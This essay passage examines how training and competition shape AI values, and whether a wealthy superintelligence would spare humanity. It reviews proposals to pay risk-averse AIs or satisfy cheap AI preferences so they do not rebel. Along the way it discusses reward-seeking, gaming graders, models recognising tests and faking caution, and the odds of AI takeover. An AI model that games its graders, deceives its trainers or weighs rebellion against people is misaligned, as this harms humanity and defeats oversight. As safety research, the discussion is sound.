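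A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has a separate habit for each kind of task, plus a general strategy of working out what the grader wants, and uses whichever is stronger. Each habit starts with a strength of 50 and the strategy with 0. Every round of training adds 1 to the strategy and 1 to the habit for that round's task. After 100 rounds on one kind of task, the habit has reached 150 and the strategy 100, so the model uses the habit. If the same 100 rounds are split equally among ten kinds of task, each habit reaches only 60 while the strategy still reaches 100, so the model uses the strategy.

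In *Physics of RL*'s toy model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

However, trying to do what the user wants is also a general strategy. In the example, it would gain strength just as fast as reward-seeking, and it might well start out stronger. Variety explains why a broad motive might replace a collection of narrow habits, but not why that motive would be reward-seeking. The obvious candidate is mistakes by graders, which give an advantage to a model that follows the grader instead of the user. *Fitness-Seekers*, from Redwood Research, argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible.

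Varied training may also fail to produce a single motive. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* suggests that this depends partly on whether a model can tell its training environments apart. If it can, it may learn a different policy for each. Suppose developers reward an agent for seizing resources in poor simulated worlds and for sharing them in rich ones. The agent could learn to be ruthless when poor and generous when rich. Its values would appear to change with its wealth, although its weights stayed the same.

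### Competition after deployment

Selection continues after training ends. Developers retire some models and build on others, and customers choose which to pay for. If customers see an agent's profits but not how it treated people, they act like careless graders, and agents that profit by mistreating people will spread. This could happen without any agent changing its values, as when obedient villages outgrew their neighbours in the example based on Morris's theory.

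Advanced AI systems might escape this pressure. An agent that cares about art could compete as hard as any other, accumulate resources, and spend them on art later. Competition would then affect agents' behavior for a while without changing their ultimate values.

This reply is weak because the agent must spend resources making sure its future versions still care about art. Suppose it spends a tenth of its resources checking each new generation, while a rival does not mind what its successors value. If the rival's resources double each generation, the careful agent's grow by a factor of only 1.8. After 20 generations, the rival's line has about eight times as much. Competition here favours a willingness to let values change, rather than any particular value.

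This advantage may be small or absent. Copying software exactly is much easier than raising a child to share one's beliefs, so checking may require few resources. A government could also limit competition between AI systems. Even without limits, competition doesn't necessarily push every system towards the same values, because what succeeds depends on what the other systems do. If most agents refuse to deal with cheats, for example, honesty could persist for a long time.

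### How far training resembles upbringing

Children acquire values partly from adults other than their parents, and language models learn from the writing of millions of people. For both people and models, experience in one area can shape conduct in another. The workers who became less authoritarian after taking part in meetings learned something general from a narrow experience, and a model may do the same when it learns to please graders on programming tasks.

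A low score in training is not much like poverty. A hungry child needs food whether or not anyone is trying to teach her. A score is a signal that the training program uses to adjust the model's weights, and the model cannot buy anything with it and does not need it to survive. An agent can also learn from thousands of simulated famines without running short of anything itself. So even if growing up poor makes people more guarded, low scores will not necessarily make a model more guarded. Their effect depends on which behaviour received higher scores.

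Models also have no obvious equivalent of the formative years. Inglehart thought that people's basic values change little after youth, but developers can retrain a finished model at any time. Even within a single training run, the gap in o3's promise-breaking widened between an earlier and a later stage. Early training may still matter a great deal, because reinforcement can strengthen only behavior that a model already shows at least occasionally.

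Retraining may also change a model less than it appears to. Højmark and colleagues worry that when developers train a reward-seeking model to stop misbehaving, it may learn only that graders penalise misbehaviour in the situations used in training. Similarly, a child may stop stealing only because her parents are watching. Her parents can check by leaving her alone, but a similar test may not work on a model, because it may recognise that it is being tested.

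## Whether an AI system with ample resources would treat people better

Some people hope an AI system would treat humanity better if it had plenty of resources. Rich people give up less by being kind, and by Morris's rough estimates, people have become less violent as their societies captured more energy. An AI that had the energy of a whole star might be gentler still.

The hope that an AI system with ample resources would treat people better has two versions. In one, wealth changes the AI's values, and it comes to care more about people. In the other, its values stay the same, but treating people well takes such a small share of its resources that even a slight concern for them is enough to motivate it.

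### Whether wealth would make an AI care more

Evidence about people gives little support to the first version. Large lottery prizes had no detectable effect on whether adults broke the law, and much of the change Inglehart measured came from younger generations replacing older ones.

Some of the causes that may have made people gentler also do not apply to an AI. Hanson thinks wealth has let people return to ways that came naturally to foragers. An AI has no forager ancestors, though it may have learned some human habits from human writing. Morris thinks industrial societies became more equal because they needed people to move freely between jobs, but an AI that ran its own mines and power plants might not need people at all. Wealth alone does not change a model's weights, so it could have a lasting effect only through further training or notes that the model kept reading.

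*Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser* makes a similar point about intelligence. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Some people do grow kinder as they learn and reflect, but the supplement attributes this to what those people want to become, and an AI may want to become something else. An AI that wanted only to make tiny titanium cubes would not choose to start caring about friendship or justice, because it would then make fewer cubes.

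This argument covers only changes that an AI would choose. The bereaved man in Strohmaier and Messerli's example lost his taste for company without choosing to, and wealth might likewise change an AI in ways it didn't choose. But those changes could just as easily make the AI less kind.

### When kindness becomes cheap

The second version needs no change in values. Suppose that an AI has r units of resources, that sparing people would cost it d of them, and that sparing people adds k to its utility. If its utility from resources is ln(r), it spares them when

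ln(r − d) + k > ln(r)

When d is small compared with r, giving up d units lowers the AI's utility by about d/r. So the AI spares people once r exceeds roughly d/k. The same rule determined when the passer-by would help a stranger.

Let d be 100 and k be 0.01, which puts the threshold at about 10,000 units.

| Resources r | Utility lost by giving up 100 units | Utility gained by sparing people | Spares them? |
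|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.105 | 0.01 | No |
| 20,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | Yes |

The result depends on the shape of the AI's utility function. If its utility is r, it spares people when r − d + k > r, or k > d. This condition doesn't depend on its wealth, so such an AI that kills people when poor will also kill them when rich. If k is zero, no amount of wealth helps with either function, because the AI gains nothing from sparing people, even though the loss from doing so may become tiny.

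Even an AI that cares a little about people may have to decide how to treat them before it is rich. It would start on Earth, where people already use the land and power it would want first. Suppose that leaving people alone halves its starting resources, and that its resources then double every year. It will always have half of what it could have had, so its loss in logarithmic utility stays at ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss would shrink only when growth slowed, because the AI is one year behind and a year's delay would then make less difference.

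People might also be dangerous to the AI. Another page of the supplement, *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, points out that they could build a rival superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Suppose that sparing people brings a one-in-a-thousand chance that a rival will reduce the AI to a single unit. With a million units, its expected loss is 0.001 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.014, which is more than the 0.01 it gains from kindness. This loss grows with wealth, for the same reason that rich people pay more to avoid a small risk of death. A rich AI could perhaps remove the danger without killing anyone, for instance by preventing people from building a rival, but that would take away much of their freedom.

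### Sunlight for Earth

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, disputes the argument by some enthusiasts for rapid AI development that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He calculates that if a superintelligence built a shell around the Sun to collect its energy, it would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that energy, or half a billionth, by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. The same fraction of the $170 billion that he gives as Bernard Arnault's fortune is $77.18, and Arnault will not send you that much just because he can afford it.

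With logarithmic utility, any k above 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ would be enough to save Earth's sunlight, but Yudkowsky's argument is about an AI for which k is zero. He notes that whether Arnault would spend $77 on a cookie depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on his $170 billion. He adds that an AI that did care would not need a large solar system to keep everyone alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

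The comparison with Arnault is imperfect, because someone who asks him for $77 wants a gift, while humanity would be asking to keep sunlight it already has. Arnault turns down most requests for money, but he also does not take $77 from strangers. Law and conscience may both restrain him, though, and a superintelligence might have no reason to fear the law. The example shows that an AI's wealth would be useless to us if it did not care about us, but it is not evidence that an AI would not care.

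People might be unable to pay a superintelligence for Earth's sunlight, because it could produce more from that sunlight than they could ever offer in exchange. Economists have long known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one produces everything more efficiently, but Yudkowsky points out that this result assumes both countries will go on existing. Horses, for example, could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was not always worth the price of their hay, and some were slaughtered.

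### Whether AIs would be slightly kind

Much therefore depends on whether k would be exactly zero. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) reprints a debate on this between Soares, Oliver Habryka and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

Christiano defined kindness as caring about what existing weak agents want, and measured it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on them. He thought humanity would spend well over a millionth. He took Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90 per cent confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, which surprised him because humanity, the one intelligent species we know of, is by his estimate at least a million times kinder. The exact share matters. If a superintelligence had the Sun's whole output, a billionth of it would be twice the sunlight that reaches Earth. A trillionth would be less than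 Earth receives, but still several hundred times the 800 gigawatts that human bodies need.

Christiano argued that such slight kindness could easily arise by accident, because an AI with a messy collection of preferences may have at least one that is kind. If it has 100 independent preferences and each has a 1 per cent chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is 63 per cent. AIs also learn from human writing, and their training often rewards them for being kind to people, or at least for seeming so. Christiano conceded that kindness would eventually disappear if training kept penalising it. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

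Soares thinks human kindness depended on many accidents of our ancestry and our brains. People may feel for others partly because they model another person's pain with the same machinery that produces their own. An AI built differently might predict our pain accurately without feeling any sympathy. Kindness also helped our ancestors find allies, but an AI could attract allies through a record of honesty instead.

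He also expects an AI's kindness to depend on its situation. It might be kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera, just as people feel a stronger urge to save a drowning child they can see than one far away. If the AI noticed this inconsistency, it might give up kindness instead of extending it to people it cannot see. Power corrupts people, and some unfamiliar kind of power might corrupt an AI. In that case, k would be a state-dependent preference and could fall as the AI grew richer.

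Yudkowsky had also listed about ten accidents that made humans kind. Christiano thought this list counted against the conclusion, because if ten separate things each made people a little kinder, kindness has many possible sources, and AIs probably have some of their own. This reply is reasonable if the ten causes are separate. But several of them may come from our ancestors' long history of living in small groups whose members depended on each other, which an AI does not share.

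Soares also doubted whether an AI's slight kindness would take a form people could live with. An AI might spend a trillionth of its resources granting people's wishes, and most people might wish for things that ruined them. He suspected that humans who met a young alien species would rather teach the aliens the meaning of friendship than give them what they asked for. Christiano replied that ordinary people who want to help a creature find out whether it likes their help, and stop if it would prefer to die. Soares then came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive but reshape them to suit itself.

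Habryka thought that even an AI with a recognisable form of kindness might abandon it after reflecting for long enough, because it might see no reason to favour the people who happen to exist over better ones it could create. Christiano doubted that humans would reason like this if they reflected for longer, and thought most people would doubt it too.

Slight kindness also does little to prevent harm when an agent has a strong reason to cause it. Christiano thinks people care a little about what cows want, but he acknowledges that they kill cows when doing so serves another goal.

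### Paying a risk-averse AI

If nobody can count on an AI's kindness, making the AI easy to bargain with may be safer. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill (2026) propose training AIs to value each additional unit of resources less than the last. Such an AI would take a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100, even though the gamble is worth $50 on average. Developers would also pay the AI for its work and let it spend the money mostly as it liked.

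They suggest aiming for the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. The utility of $40 is then 0.330, while a half-chance of $100 is worth only 0.316. Every extra dollar adds something, but utility never rises above 1.

Suppose that this AI cares nothing for people and has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe, but gets nothing if it fails. An AI that valued every dollar equally would rebel unless people offered it more than half the universe. The risk-averse AI assigns the universe a utility of at most 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. If it sees a 51 per cent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating, then cooperating is worth 0.51 × u(x), where u(x) is the utility of x dollars. This exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. If the AI discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, that equals a steady wage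 of about 10 cents a day.

Getting richer would not change this AI's attitude to gambles. Another $1,000 multiplies every difference in utility by the same small number, so the AI still ranks its options in the same order. An agent with logarithmic utility, by contrast, would take the sure $40 if it had $10 but gamble on the $100 if it had $1,000. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that their function models people poorly, but they want an AI that does not become more willing to rebel as its wealth grows.

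Developers would not have to hit the target level of risk aversion exactly. An AI 10,000 times less averse to risk would still cooperate for about $3.94 million, which might be a low price for a superintelligence's work. But an AI much more averse to risk would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394.

The bargain works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. An AI that is almost certain of winning will rebel whatever its wage. More resources would usually improve its chances, so they could make it more likely to rebel. Thornley and MacAskill therefore want to hire earlier, weaker AIs, which could reveal any bad goals of their own and help make later AIs safe.

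Training on small gambles may also fail to affect how an AI thinks about taking over the world. Thornley and MacAskill report that in early experiments, risk aversion carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to enormous stakes. Developers would have to rely on this carry-over because they cannot safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over. Thornley has said he is unsure whether training can make superintelligences reliably risk-averse.

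### Satisfying cheap preferences

A satiable preference is one that a limited amount of resources can fully satisfy. Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) that developers should give AIs what they want when doing so takes few resources. Almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal if that were the only way to eat, but people who get hungry can still be good as long as they can get food honestly. An AI might similarly have learned to want its grader to give it high scores. Developers can provide those scores with almost no resources, and refusing would give the AI a reason to cheat.

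Mallen wants, in effect, to keep the AI above the desperation threshold, below which it would gamble. Among the things that are easy to provide, he would look for a reward that the AI likes about as much as a 99 per cent chance of getting its favourite. Developers would then give it this reward after every task unless they caught it undermining their control. If all its unwanted preferences are easy to satisfy, the AI has no reason to rebel until its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that developers will keep providing the reward. An AI that is 90 per cent confident would need about an 89 per cent chance of success.

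Satisfying an AI might also improve its work. Mallen considers an AI that mostly wants to help but cheats on tasks because it also wants high scores. If it already has the scores, its wish to help may influence its behavior more. This would matter most for work that people cannot easily check, such as research on AI safety.

First, developers have to find out what the AI wants. When Mallen tried his procedure twice on Claude Opus 4.6, it reluctantly chose a donation to charity the first time and refused both options the second time. It generally denied having preferences. The denial may be accurate, or the model may have inferred from its training that it should not admit to any.

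A satisfied AI may also turn to more dangerous goals. In Mallen's example, 90 per cent of an AI's motivation comes from wants that are easy to satisfy and 10 per cent from an ambition to gain power. Once developers satisfy the easy wants, nearly all of its remaining motivation is ambition, although it would still fear losing its rewards if caught. Similarly, well-fed subjects of a hated government have more time to organise a rebellion. So satisfying an AI's easy wants makes it safer only if its other goals are harmless or weak.

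### One insatiable preference

The supplement's page *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* raises a more general objection. It argues that an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, and will want the rest of the universe's resources for that one. For comparison, a diver who runs out of air will fight for oxygen, but nobody on the surface hoards it. The same person may want to go on improving the world for as long as there are easy ways to do so. Their preferences taken together are therefore insatiable, even though the desire for oxygen can be satisfied.

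According to the page, even a simple goal may be insatiable. An AI that wanted only to paint a particular car red could always spend more energy on checking that the car was red and on defending it against anyone who might paint it blue. Chimpanzees show what can happen to a species that lives on resources others want. Many people care about chimpanzees, but people also want land and wood, and they can take the chimpanzees' forest without giving up any land they already have.

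The reasoning is much like Christiano's. The more preferences an AI has, the more likely it is to have a kind one, and also an insatiable one. An AI may well have both, in which case its behavior depends on how quickly the insatiable preference weakens as the AI grows richer.

Suppose an AI with resources r has utility ln(r) + m × r, plus k if it spares people. The m × r term is a preference for more resources that doesn't weaken as r grows. If sparing people means giving up d resources, it reduces the utility the AI gets from resources by about d/r + m × d. As r grows, d/r approaches zero but m × d stays the same, so the AI never spares people if k is less than m × d. With d = 100 and k = 0.01, this happens whenever m is above 0.0001.

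But an agent can always want more resources and still value each additional unit less. The function ln(r) has no upper limit, yet an agent with that utility spares people once it is rich enough. The objection therefore applies most strongly to an AI with at least one preference like m × r, which doesn't weaken as r grows. Yudkowsky thinks such preferences are likely because a goal that covers the whole world is simpler than one with limits built in, but nobody has shown that training usually produces them.

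Thornley and MacAskill do not need the AI to be satisfied either. Their AI would always prefer more money, but $394 already gives it a utility of 0.98. Gaining the rest of the universe could add only 0.02, which is too little to justify a serious risk of losing its wage.

Their reply assumes that training can give an AI's deeper goals this shape, so they want to pay it in real money rather than points. An AI could easily be risk-averse about points while still wanting as many paperclips as possible. But if each dollar buys one more paperclip and the AI values every paperclip equally, it cannot be risk-averse about dollars unless it is irrational or badly misinformed. They therefore conjecture that training it to be risk-averse about dollars would change how it values paperclips. They acknowledge that an AI that already had large ambitions might only pretend to be cautious. They hope that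 the AI would learn risk aversion before it learned to deceive its trainers, because risk aversion is a fairly simple pattern.

They also have an answer to the endless wish for certainty and defence. In one example, an AI likes blue paperclips, hates red ones, and faces a 20 per cent chance that somebody will make 2,000 red ones. Rebelling would cut this risk to 10 per cent. If the AI cooperates, the risk stays at 20 per cent, but in about half of the cases where the red paperclips are made, it will also have wages to spend on 394 blue ones. It would then judge the disaster only about a fiftieth as bad, so it very narrowly prefers to cooperate. Thornley thinks almost any goal allows this kind of partial progress. Even an AI that cared only about paperclips in the year 3000 could launch some into space now.

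Mallen largely concedes the objection. He does not expect satisfied wants to restrain a vastly superhuman AI, and he relies on separate tests to find dangerous ambitions before AI reaches that level. Thornley and MacAskill likewise offer no wage that would restrain an AI sure of victory, because such an AI would risk nothing by taking even the last 0.02 of utility. People's survival would then depend on k again. Even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems would begin on Earth, and it might make the planet uninhabitable because it had no reason to take more care.
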